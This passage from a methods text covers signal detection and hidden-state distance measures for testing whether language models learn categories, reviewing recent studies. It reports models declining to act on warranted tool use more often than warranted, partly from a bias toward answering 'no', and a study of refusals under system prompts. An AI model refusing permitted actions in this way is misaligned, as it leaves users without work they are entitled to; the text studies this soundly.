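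In the second experiment, 44 other listeners heard the same words while judging whether two items were the same, a task meant to avoid bias because it gave them no obvious reason to develop one. The middle sounds again differed between the groups, by 0.57 to 0.69 units, but this time the criteria also differed, at 2.33 and 2.05, so the task had apparently produced a bias anyway. The researchers estimated that the difference in criterion accounted for about a third of the effect on naming.

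They concluded that the categories had changed. The moving peak makes a bias confined to the naming test unlikely, but the rest of the case is weaker. The researchers called the signal detection analysis exploratory, partly because each listener had named each sound only ten times and they had to pool everyone's answers. The criterion values also look fragile. The values 2.05 and 2.33 are the z-values of 98 and 99 percent, so they seem to depend on how nearly unanimous listeners were about a sound at the end of the range. If the last one or two percent of answers were accidental, those rates would hardly change when the criterion moved, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the change to the middle sounds. Even if the mapping from sounds to categories did change, the change could be in the readout, while the sounds themselves were represented as before.

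### A border that moves without a category

A naming border can also shift without people learning anything about categories. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, people played a game with a blue saber in one hand and a green one in the other. They struck each approaching cube with the saber that better matched its coloured stripe, making about 55 choices a minute. The researchers defined the border as the hue at which people chose the two sabers equally often.

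In some 16-minute blocks, the researchers moved the whole range of hues one step towards blue or green. The border between blue and green moved in the same direction, on average about half as far as the range. The border between pink and purple shifted in the same way.

Further experiments tested simpler explanations. The border still moved when the researchers balanced the hues so that people would use each saber about equally often. It also moved when the researchers kept the sabers the same in every block and never showed a stripe of exactly the same hue. In the last experiment, ten people saw only shades of green, with no boundary between named colours anywhere in the range. The point at which they switched sabers still shifted with the range, and the effect was very large (F(2, 18) = 109.25). The researchers attribute all these results to a range effect, in which people's judgements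 adapt to the set of stimuli they have recently seen.

A range effect in the test cannot explain the difference between the two groups of listeners in Buffalo, because both groups heard the same seven sounds. But it could easily mislead someone who tests a model on one set of squiggles before training and a different set afterwards. The training pictures might also shift the border if they contain more sharply bent squiggles than gently bent ones. The random-name control from the last section would show how far the border moves when there is no category to learn.

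### Taking the measures from a language model

A person who answers "different" gives the experimenter a single word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the tester can use these probabilities as a graded measure of the evidence behind its answer. The usual quantity is the log-odds:

L = ln[P("different") / P("same")].

If the model gives "different" a probability of 0.6 and "same" a probability of 0.3, L is ln 2, or about 0.69. When L is above zero, "different" is the more likely answer.

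Suppose three different pairs have log-odds of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.2, and three identical pairs have 0.1, −0.5 and −1.5. With the criterion at zero, the model calls two of the three different pairs and one of the three identical pairs "different". Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the ROC curve. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen different pair has higher log-odds than a randomly chosen identical pair. Here the different pair has higher log-odds in 8 of the 9 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89.

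Adding 1 to all six values makes the model call all three different pairs "different", but also two of the three identical ones. The order of the pairs has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.89. A constant shift towards one answer, however large, can therefore change the model's answers but not the AUC.

Laubrock, who studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, converts the area under the ROC curve (AUC) into sensitivity with the formula d′ = √2 · z(AUC). An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of 1, and 0.92 to a d′ of 2. An AUC below 0.5 means that identical pairs tend to look more different than different ones. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer cannot cause this.

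Laubrock also found that models' one-word answers often depended on which option the question mentioned first. The remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the log-odds. This removes a preference for the first option if it adds as much to the log-odds in one order as it subtracts in the other. It does not fully remove a preference whose strength depends on the order or on the pair.

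Other words in the prompt matter too. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same measures to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. Changing the instructions before the request mainly affected bias. A tester who compares a model before and after training should therefore use exactly the same prompt both times.

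The simple formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and compared the evidence for their correct and incorrect answers. If the curves are equally wide, plotting z(H) against z(F) at different criteria gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, a more lenient criterion that raises z(F) by 1 raises z(H) by only 0.6, so the calculated d′ falls by 0.4 although discrimination has not changed. A stricter criterion would also produce a spurious gain. The AUC calculated directly from the log-odds avoids this problem.

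Cacioli also tested whether raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, would move only the criterion. It moved the criterion but also raised the AUC, even though the models answered fewer questions correctly. In those experiments, the temperature changed which answers the models produced, and so which answers were judged. For the squiggles, a tester can avoid this problem by taking the log-odds directly, without sampling an answer.

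### Separating the two across 44 models

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open models that had to decide whether an action was warranted. Accuracy alone can hide a difference in criterion. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have (c = 0.76), while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have (c = −0.64).

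To compare criteria between models, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions with a common scale of evidence. Each describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring things to normal, from −3 to +3, and "yes" is correct for any score above zero. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

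P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(score − τ)]).

The slope *a* measures sensitivity, because a model that separates good actions from bad ones changes its answer sharply as the score rises. The criterion τ is the score at which the curve crosses one half.

Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. The criterion was less predictable. For example, two releases of the same size, both named Mistral-Small-24B, had values of +2.18 and −1.10. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the researchers could determine the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of these answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. The exact values of τ call for some caution, because 9 of the 21 models never reached 50% "yes" answers at any score, and their τ is only the point where the fitted curve would cross 50%.

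A model may also say "no" too often because it is biased toward the word itself. To check this, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" now meant acting. If τ₀ is the model's threshold on the evidence and b is its bias toward "no", the ordinary question gives τ₀ + b and the reversed one gives τ₀ − b. For GLM-4-32B the two values were 2.56 and about −4.28. Half their sum is −0.86 and half their difference is 3.42, so the model's apparent caution came from its bias toward the word "no". The same was true of three other models, while the remaining twelve stayed cautious after this correction.

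Dong and colleagues also changed the two quantities by training. They first added a fixed pattern to a model's hidden states that made it readier to answer "yes", then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the result. Separately, they trained the original model on the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, tested on questions that it had not seen in training, the results were:

| | Sensitivity (a) | Criterion (τ) | Accuracy |
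|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 | +2.33 | 0.60 |
| After imitating the altered copy | 0.55 | −2.11 | 0.64 |
| After training on correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 0.78 |

The small rise in sensitivity after imitation was not statistically significant. So training can shift a model's criterion a long way without changing its discrimination much, and accuracy can still improve if the model was too cautious at first. Training on correct answers changed both criterion and discrimination. Training a model on the names of squiggles could also change both, so evidence of a shifted criterion would not rule out a gain in discrimination.

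Training on correct answers made the models better at these particular questions, but the gain also did not carry over consistently to other tests of when to act. On those tests, sensitivity rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

### When d′ gives no answer

A perfect score makes d′ infinite, because z(1) has no finite value. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of pairs of each kind. A model that makes no mistakes on 50 different and 50 identical pairs then has a d′ of 4.7. With 500 pairs of each kind, a perfect score gives 6.2. Near the ceiling, d′ depends more on the length of the test than on the model, and the test has no room to measure improvement from training.

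At the other extreme, a model can score zero because it cannot separate the pairs or because it gives one answer to everything, as Qwen3-0.6B did when it said "yes" to practically all of the tool questions. If the problem is only an extreme criterion, the log-odds may still put the pairs in the right order. If the model chooses by the position of the option, averaging over both orders removes that preference but may leave nothing else to measure. Position can also distort estimates of sensitivity. When Dong and colleagues offered lettered options with "no" first, the ranking of the models by sensitivity correlated with the original ranking at only 0.58, compared with at least 0.87 for most other rewordings. A d′ of zero in such a test is weak evidence of what the model represents. The best test pairs are those that the untrained model gets right more often than chance but still often gets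 wrong.

A real rise in d′ can also come from naming alone. Suppose a trained model compares two squiggles by naming each one separately and answering "different" if the names differ. If two squiggles on opposite sides of the boundary are called tobs 90 and 10 percent of the time, as in the last section, the names will differ on 82 percent of trials that pair them and 18 percent of trials that show the same squiggle twice, which gives a d′ of 1.8. For two squiggles called tobs 95 and 85 percent of the time, the figures are 18.5 and 17.5 percent, and d′ is only 0.04. The model would show a large advantage at the boundary, with no bias towards either answer, even if training had not changed its internal representations of the squiggles.

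## Changed representation: measuring distances inside a model

Naming alone can produce an advantage at the boundary, so a tester has to measure the model's hidden states instead of its answers to find out whether the representation has changed. The test still uses matched pairs, but it compares distances between hidden states rather than scores.

### From hidden states to a table of distances

The tester first picks items at equal steps along the dimension that defines the categories and shows each one to the model in several contexts. A squiggle, for example, might vary in length, size and place on the page. At every layer, the tester records the hidden state at a chosen position and averages it over the contexts, which gives one vector per item per layer.

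The next step is to compute the distance between every pair of vectors. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between them, ‖u − v‖. Cosine distance is

1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and depends only on the angle between them. Training may lengthen all of a model's hidden states, which would increase every Euclidean distance but leave the cosine distances as they were. The tester measures each checkpoint separately, so it does not matter whether a given number in the vector still has the same role after training.

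Suppose four squiggles have bends of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the boundary between tobs and veks lies between 2 and 3. The measured distances in this table are invented.

| Pair | Categories | Continuous formula | Boundary formula | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | both tobs | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 and 3 | tob and vek | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 and 4 | both veks | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
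| 1 and 3 | tob and vek | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 and 4 | tob and vek | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 4 | tob and vek | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Comparing average distances would be misleading because most pairs of a tob and a vek differ more in bend than two members of one category do. Even before training, the average distance between a tob and a vek is 0.20, twice the distance between members of one category. The matched pairs to compare are the three that are one step apart in bend. Their distances are equal before training, and afterwards the distance across the category boundary is 2.25 times each of the other two. If all three distances had grown equally, extra weight on bend would explain the change.

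To use all the pairs, the tester compares two formulas for the distance between items i and j:

continuous: d = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

boundary: d = |xᵢ − xⱼ| + λB

Here x is the amount of bend, B is 1 for a pair that crosses the boundary and 0 otherwise, and λ is a fixed extra distance, set to 1 in the table. A rank correlation then measures how closely each formula's ordering of the pairs matches their order by measured distance. After training, the correlation is 1.00 for the boundary formula and 0.95 for the continuous one. A small difference between the correlations may therefore reflect a large stretch, since the distance at the boundary has more than doubled relative to its neighbours.

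Regression gives a clearer idea of size. In the table, after training, each step of bend adds 0.08 to the distance and crossing the boundary adds another 0.10. Bend alone explains 86 percent of the variation in the distances, and the two together explain all of it. (Each item appears in several pairs, so ordinary significance tests are too optimistic. The usual remedy, the Mantel test, shuffles the items thousands of times and counts how often a shuffled table fits as well as the real one.)

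### Why learning should stretch the boundary

Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, trained small networks in two stages. A network first learned to reproduce its inputs from noisy copies, without any categories, and then learned to name the categories from corrections. The researchers measured distances in the network's hidden layer after each stage and calculated

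separation = D_AB(second stage) − D_AB(first stage)

compression = ½[(D_A + D_B)(second stage) − (D_A + D_B)(first stage)]

where D_AB is the average distance between members of different categories, and D_A and D_B are the average distances within each category. Categorical perception would make the first quantity positive, the second negative, or both.

Each input was a list of features with two possible values. Some features always matched the category and the rest were random. The networks learned to name at least 99 percent of the inputs correctly, but the distances did not always change much. When most features matched the category, the first stage had already separated the two groups, and the network only had to learn their names. Thériault and colleagues compare this to someone who has seen hundreds of cats and cars and then learns what to call them. When fewer features were useful,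 training gave those features more weight and the others less, so the categories moved apart and the members of each moved closer together. With only one or two useful features, the separation shrank again, because the network ignored so much of the input that all distances fell.

A model could therefore learn to name squiggles perfectly without any stretching if the untrained copy already separated tobs and veks well. These simulations do not explain a peak at a boundary, because a feature with two values has no boundary along it and the networks changed the weight of whole features. In a person, that change would count as selective attention.

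Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning*, explain why the stretching should be local. If a network's units are noisy, it registers the bend of each squiggle with a small error. That error may change the name the network gives a squiggle near the category boundary, but not one well inside a category. A network with limited precision therefore names squiggles most accurately if it is most precise near the boundary.

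The formal version uses Fisher information, a measure of how much a small change in x alters a set of probabilities. One such quantity describes the categories:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x),

where P(y|x) is the probability that an item at x belongs to category y, P′ is its rate of change, and the sum runs over the categories. The other, F_code(x), describes how much the network's activity changes, relative to its noise, when x changes slightly. In a large network, the information about categories that the noise destroys is approximately

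½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx,

where p(x) is how common items at x are. Training that reduces this loss makes F_code large wherever F_cat is large.

For two categories whose probabilities follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve with slope s, F_cat equals s²P(1 − P). This is 0.25s² at the category boundary, where P is 0.5, and about 0.05s² where P is 0.95. With an ideal readout, d′ for a small step δx is δx√F_code. If F_code equaled F_cat, d′ for the same step would be about 2.3 times as large at the boundary as where P is 0.95.

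Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked this in networks trained on handwritten digits, using a series of images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. Before training, the distances between neighbouring images were roughly equal. After training, they peaked clearly where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9, and more strongly in deeper layers. Another network learned to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Its test series went from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog, so it included changes within each species. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far apart mainly where the species changed. In the earliest layers, the distances followed raw differences between the pictures and peaked where a tongue appeared.

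Stretching almost inevitably peaks just before the output, because a network must produce different activity there to give two different names. In a vision-language model, stretching at the final position is therefore weak evidence of a perceptual change. It would be much better evidence if it appeared at the picture's positions, in layers well before the answer.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, extended the theory to networks with many layers and found that the peak need not lie on the boundary. If the two categories are equally variable bell curves, F_cat is largest at the boundary. If veks vary more than tobs, the peak shifts to the vek side. The shift is usually small but can be large when one category varies much more than the other. A tester can avoid the problem by making the categories equally variable, or can decide in advance to accept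 a peak one step from the boundary.

The 2025 paper also supports using cosine distance. Fisher information is hard to calculate in a deep network, but Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal could calculate it exactly for the digits, and along the series from 4 to 9 it had almost the same shape as the cosine distance between neighbours. The exact calculation relied on each unit's noise being independent, so the agreement might not hold more widely. The theory assumes a large network, weak noise and training on the full distribution of inputs, but a language model normally computes its hidden states without noise, and a team may fine-tune it on only a few thousand squiggles. So the theory gives a reason to look for a peak, but a missing peak would not show that the model had failed to learn.

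### Number boundaries in six language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied the comparison of formulas to written numbers, with the number of digits as the category. Cacioli gave six models from five families, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, short sentences containing the numbers from 4 to 20, and averaged the hidden states over four sentences per number. Cacioli defined the distance between two numbers as the difference between their logarithms, because earlier work had found that language models space numbers roughly logarithmically, and fixed λ at 1 in advance.

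The boundary formula fitted better than the continuous one in every layer Cacioli had designated as primary (15 to 23 layers per model). The same was true for the numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100. As controls, Cacioli placed false boundaries at 15, among the numbers 11 to 19, and at 150, among the numbers 130 to 170. In the table, "advantage" means the boundary formula's average rank correlation minus the continuous formula's.

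| Model | Advantage at 10 | Extra variation explained at 10 | Advantage at 100 | Advantage at 150 (control) | Advantage at hot/cold boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 5% | 0.319 | 0.017 | −0.062 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 15% | 0.268 | 0.042 | −0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 17% | 0.279 | 0.016 | −0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 8% | 0.162 | 0.012 | −0.009 |
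| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 27% | 0.476 | 0.012 | −0.039 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 7% | 0.305 | 0.016 | −0.069 |

At 15, the continuous formula fitted better in all six models. The distances between successive numbers are consistent with this. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps, while the step at the false boundary of 15 was 0.9 to 1.1 times as long. A logarithmic scale does not explain the longer step from 9 to 10, because on that scale the step is almost exactly average for the numbers from 4 to 20.

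The advantage was about 4 to 14 times as large at 100 as at 10. Cacioli attributes this to a bigger change in written form, but the continuous formula also had more room for improvement at 100. Its best correlation in each model ranged from 0.60 to 0.93 for the numbers near 10 and from 0.14 to 0.44 for those near 100.

A boost of 1 is very large on this scale. In natural logarithms, 9 and 10 differ by 0.11 and 4 and 9 by 0.81, so the boundary formula puts 9 farther from 10 than from 4. It puts every pair that crosses the boundary farther apart than every pair that does not. Such an extreme formula is unlikely to fit best unless the boundary has a substantial effect, so its success at 10 and 100 is evidence of such an effect. Where it does not fit best, there may still be a small effect.

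This matters for the temperature condition, in which the models read temperatures from −20 to 100 °C. English divides these into cold and hot at about 22 °C, but the written form of the numbers doesn't change there. The continuous formula fitted better in all six models, and Cacioli concludes that a category in language is not enough to stretch the distances. That conclusion may be too strong. Cacioli also tested a control boundary at 43 °C, and in four of the six models the gap between the boundary formula and the better-fitting continuous one was smaller at 22 °C than at 43 °C (0.009 against 0.063 in Qwen). A small effect of the words "hot" and "cold" could produce that pattern. Temperatures below zero also have a minus sign, which changes the written form within the cold category and counts against a boundary at 22 °C. Cacioli acknowledges that hot and cold are vague categories and that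 sharper ones would make a better test.

Another control replaced the numbers with 17 invented words such as "blicket". The advantage at the corresponding boundary was between −0.023 and 0.004 when the words had no order, and between 0.004 and 0.017 when a preamble gave them one. Cacioli treats the second result as a weak categorical effect, but an order alone gives no reason for a boundary at that point. The result may instead show how large an advantage can arise without a category. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the advantage at 10 was only about twice the advantage for the ordered words, so the case for a category boundary in that model depends more on the regression and on the length of the step from 9 to 10.

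### Geometry without names, and geometry without effects

Cacioli also asked the models whether each number had one digit or two. Gemma switched sharply at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama-3-8B-Instruct never favoured the two-digit answer. Mistral and Phi gave each answer about half the time once Cacioli averaged over the order of the options. (The base version of Llama is not trained to follow such instructions, so the task was uninformative for it.) Yet all of these models had the stretched distances, and the boundary effect explained the most extra variation in Phi.

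It is less certain that the models cannot name the category. Mistral's answers were strongly biased toward one position in the list of options, which may have hidden what the model represents. Llama and Mistral also identified the larger of two numbers correctly at least 99.9 percent of the time, so some wording would probably get them to distinguish one digit from two. Changing the wording moved the switch point by more than two numbers in Gemma and Phi. The safer conclusion is that stretched distances can occur in a model that fails a particular naming test.

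The models' near-perfect scores at comparing numbers made d′ useless, so Cacioli measured confidence, defined as the size of the log-odds between the two options. Five of the six models, all but Phi, were more confident about pairs that crossed the boundary than about equally distant pairs that did not. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, confidence averaged 8.39 for pairs that crossed the boundary and 7.77 for those that did not.

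Cacioli tested whether the stretched geometry affects answers by intervening on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He trained a probe to separate the numbers below 10 from the rest, then pushed the model's hidden states along the probe's direction, one layer at a time. (The paper calls this activation patching, although it adds to the states rather than replacing them.) At layer 5, the strongest push changed the model's confidence by 0.621. At layer 8, the change was 0.242 in the opposite direction, and at layers 16, 23 and 27 it was 0.018, 0.058 and 0.010. The boundary was clearest in the middle and later layers, where the intervention hardly affected the answers.

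The drop looks smaller when compared with the control. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed confidence by 0.009 at layer 5 and by 0.001 at layer 27, so a push of that size may matter less later in the network. The effect of the category direction fell from about 70 times that of random pushes to between 11 and 34 times. The task was also to say which number was larger, and the number of digits is only a partial clue to that. Still, a clear pattern of distances, like a successful probe, does not show that the model uses that information.

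Cacioli trained nothing, so these experiments provide little evidence about what learning does. The stretching was already present in the base version of Llama, before the last stage of training taught it to follow instructions, but even the base version had been trained on a vast number of numerals. Ideally, the comparison would include a copy of the same model saved before any exposure to the category.

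The other difficulty is that the boundary coincides with a change in how the numbers are written. Four of the five families split "10" into more pieces than "9", so stretching could arise from the format of the input. Llama is an exception, since it receives each number up to at least 100 as a single piece, with no direct information about how many digits it contains. Its advantage at 100 was nevertheless the second largest of the six. Cacioli takes this to mean that a change in the number of characters is enough to cause stretching, but the model never receives the characters. Llama more likely learned from its training text that one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers appear in different contexts. That would be a learned effect, although nobody taught the model the category. The squiggles avoid both difficulties, because the picture doesn't change suddenly between a tob and a vek,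 and the untrained copy has had no exposure to either name.

### Equating inputs for a model

A tester can choose pairs of pictures that differ equally in pixel values or look equally different to people, but the model may not represent the pairs as equally different.

Colour is a useful test because researchers have measured human colour discrimination thoroughly. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) reports more than 68,000 trials in which Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B picked the odd colour out, judged whether two colours were the same, or matched colours in sets of three. The best predictor of their performance was CIEDE2000, a formula designed to match the differences that people see, which consistently did better than distances between pixel values. But at the point where the picture enters Qwen3-VL, pixel distance explained 97 percent of the variation in the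 distances between the model's vectors, and CIEDE2000 explained 46 percent. Two pairs of colours could therefore be equally far apart when they enter the model and unequally far apart some layers later.

Image encoders on their own may match people less well. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, sampled 500 colours around each of 18 reference colours, half of which people can hardly tell from the reference. For each of 50 encoders, they took the 250 colours closest to the reference by cosine distance and measured their overlap with that half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best encoder scored about 0.22. If the measure works as the paper describes it, choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would score about 0.33, so the result is hard to interpret. The maps of the distances are more informative. They show that in every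 encoder, distance from the reference grew faster in some colour directions than in others, and that the pattern depended on the hue.

When the underlying scale is this uneven, a tester can subtract the ordinary colour differences statistically. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, did this for eleven image encoders and 330 standard colours, using human colour categories with gradual borders. They correlated the encoder's distances (m) with distances based on category membership (f), while controlling for CIEDE2000 distances (l):

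p = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml ρ_fl) / √[(1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²)],

where each ρ is a rank correlation. Suppose the encoder's distances correlate at 0.6 with the categories and 0.7 with colour difference, and the categories correlate at 0.6 with colour difference. The partial correlation is then only 0.32. In one real case, an encoder named OpenCLIP-L, a correlation of 0.44 with the categories fell to −0.03, so ordinary colour differences accounted for all of it.

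The highest partial correlations, around 0.46, came from two encoders that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without names or captions. Igali and Shamoi suggest that this kind of training preserves colour in more detail. The correlations may also be high because these encoders follow pixel values closely. Igali and Shamoi calculated category membership from hue, saturation and intensity, which come directly from pixel values, so the encoders might agree with the categories even after controlling for CIEDE2000, which is only one measure of colour distance.

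A network can also appear to have human categories without stretching distances at their boundaries. In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) trained a simple classifier on each network's internal states to find the odd colour among four images. Akbarinia then tested each colour by showing two images of it and one image each of two typical colours, such as green and blue. Whichever typical colour the classifier did not pick as the odd one counted as the better match. Repeating this for all 28 pairs of eight typical colours let Akbarinia assign each tested colour to a category and compare the result with human naming.

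Networks trained only to recognise objects agreed with people on up to 76 percent of colours. The image layers of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, reached 89 percent, and CLIP with its language part reached 95 percent. Captions may have shaped how CLIP represents colour, although it also learned from different pictures. The task mattered even more, since agreement ranged from 16 to 82 percent among 24 networks that had the same design and training pictures but had learned different tasks.

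A much simpler rule, which assigned each colour to the typical colour with the nearest pixel values, scored 68 percent, though it did far worse than the networks when Akbarinia counted only confident assignments. The rule has no special sensitivity at boundaries and produces categories only because the test forces a choice. Akbarinia also found that the networks' graded preferences among the eight colours were often similar even when the winning category differed. Agreement with human categories is therefore not evidence of categorical perception. Testing for that still requires matched pairs.

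For the squiggles, the untrained copy of the model is the fairest baseline. Comparing each pair's distance with its distance at the same layer in that copy removes most of the unevenness that existed before training. Some remains because cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so a pair that starts far apart has less room to move farther apart. It is therefore still worth choosing pairs that start at similar distances in the layers of most interest.

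## Changed readout: from what a model represents to what it answers

When a model answers with one of two words, the log-odds between them are, in the last step of its readout, a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. A shift in the criterion adds a constant to this sum, whereas a larger change in readout changes how much each feature of the input contributes to it.

Suppose a model has to say whether a squiggle is a vek, and its log-odds are

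L = w × bend + v × length + k.

Only bend distinguishes the categories. If veks bend 2 units more than tobs on average, and bend and length vary independently within each category with a standard deviation of 1, then

d′ = 2w / √(w² + v²).

With w = 1 and v = 2, d′ is 0.89. If training swaps the two weights, d′ rises to 1.79. If w becomes −1 while v stays at 2, d′ is −0.89, and tobs get higher scores for "vek" than veks do. The constant k is not in the formula, so a bias cannot push sensitivity below chance. A probe with weights fitted to the task would reach a d′ of 2 in all three cases, because the model represents bend and length the same way in each.

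### A misplaced threshold or a misused feature

When a probe succeeds but the model's answers fail, the decision threshold may be the only cause. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from sets of premises. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the model's own log-odds reached 0.89. Moving the decision threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, so most of the information that seemed hidden had reached the output.

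Villuri and colleagues distinguish this from two other failures. If the probe succeeds and the log-odds are at chance, the readout misses information that the model represents. If both are near chance, the model may not represent the information at all. Both were near chance when models had to track an ant along a path too long for them (0.54 for the log-odds and 0.58 for the probe).

The readout can also use a feature with the wrong sign. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in models' activity that line up with examples of a concept but make the model express that concept less when strengthened. A probe based on such a direction would detect the concept, even though the direction pushes the model's output away from it.

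### Judging who wrote a text

The most thorough study of changed readout is by Laubrock, who examined how models' judgements change during post-training, the stages that turn a model trained to predict text (the base model) into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues. Six base models and their post-trained versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt.

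A second task was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The table gives the sensitivity of the answers before and after post-training, with the median for probes in the last row.

| Model | Authorship, chats | Authorship, textbooks | Truth, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
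| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 3.70 | 4.54 |

(A few values are uncertain because the model gave the two answer words only about a third of its probability or less. These are the final value for OLMo 3 on the textbooks and the base values for both Gemma models on the negated statements.)

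On authorship, the post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. Sensitivity changed by an average of −0.34 across the six models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Sensitivity therefore tended to fall across models and prompts, but it might rise or fall in a single comparison.

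The negative values mean that the models' preference for "AI" was stronger for texts by people than for texts by AI, not that the models gave a great many wrong answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts.

Laubrock found that most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI, even though the human messages in these chats contained more long words and adjectives. Laubrock suggests that the models may hold an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, but the study could not test this.

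Supervised fine-tuning fixed the answers of both Apertus and OLMo 2 on the negated statements. The probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but Apertus's answers put them in the wrong order and OLMo 2's distinguished them only weakly. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" hints at the cause. In the two base models, it ordered the negated statements backwards (−1.28 and −1.43), as it would if it measured whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the negation. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ordered them correctly (0.69 and 3.05).

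### What a successful probe proves

In Laubrock's study, a probe reached a d′ of 3.70 while the models' answers were near zero. The controls make it doubtful that this gap shows the models represent who wrote a text but don't report it. A classifier that used only word frequencies, with no access to any model, scored 1.73 on the chats, more than the median probe. On the other two sets of texts, its AUC was at least 0.99. A probe on the average of the chat messages' input vectors, before the network had processed them, scored 1.48.

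The information was therefore in the vocabulary and style of the texts, so a probe could have found it even in a model that simply passed the words along. The probe also had an advantage over the model because it had been trained on labelled texts of the same kind. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the answers improved reliably in 8 of 11 conditions with the chats and in 4 of 6 with the textbooks. Some of the gap between probe and answer thus arose because the model lacked information about which properties went with which label. Base and post-trained models still differed with these examples in the prompt. On the chats, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after it.

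Probes can also differ in which features they use as signs of AI. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5. A judge who learned the right rule for newspapers and applied it to chats would also score below chance. Negative sensitivity cannot come from bias alone, but it does not show that the readout has reversed a feature the model represents correctly.

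For the squiggles, the equivalent control is a classifier trained on simple measurements of the pictures. If it separates tobs from veks as well as a probe on the hidden states does, the probe's accuracy shows only that the squiggles' bend is visible in the pictures.

### A sentence that should move only the criterion

Laubrock also tested whether models would treat a statement about base rates as a reason to shift their criterion. The prompt mentioned that 20 percent of the texts in the study were by AI, or that 80 percent were. An ideal judge would add the same amount to the log-odds for every text:

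ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

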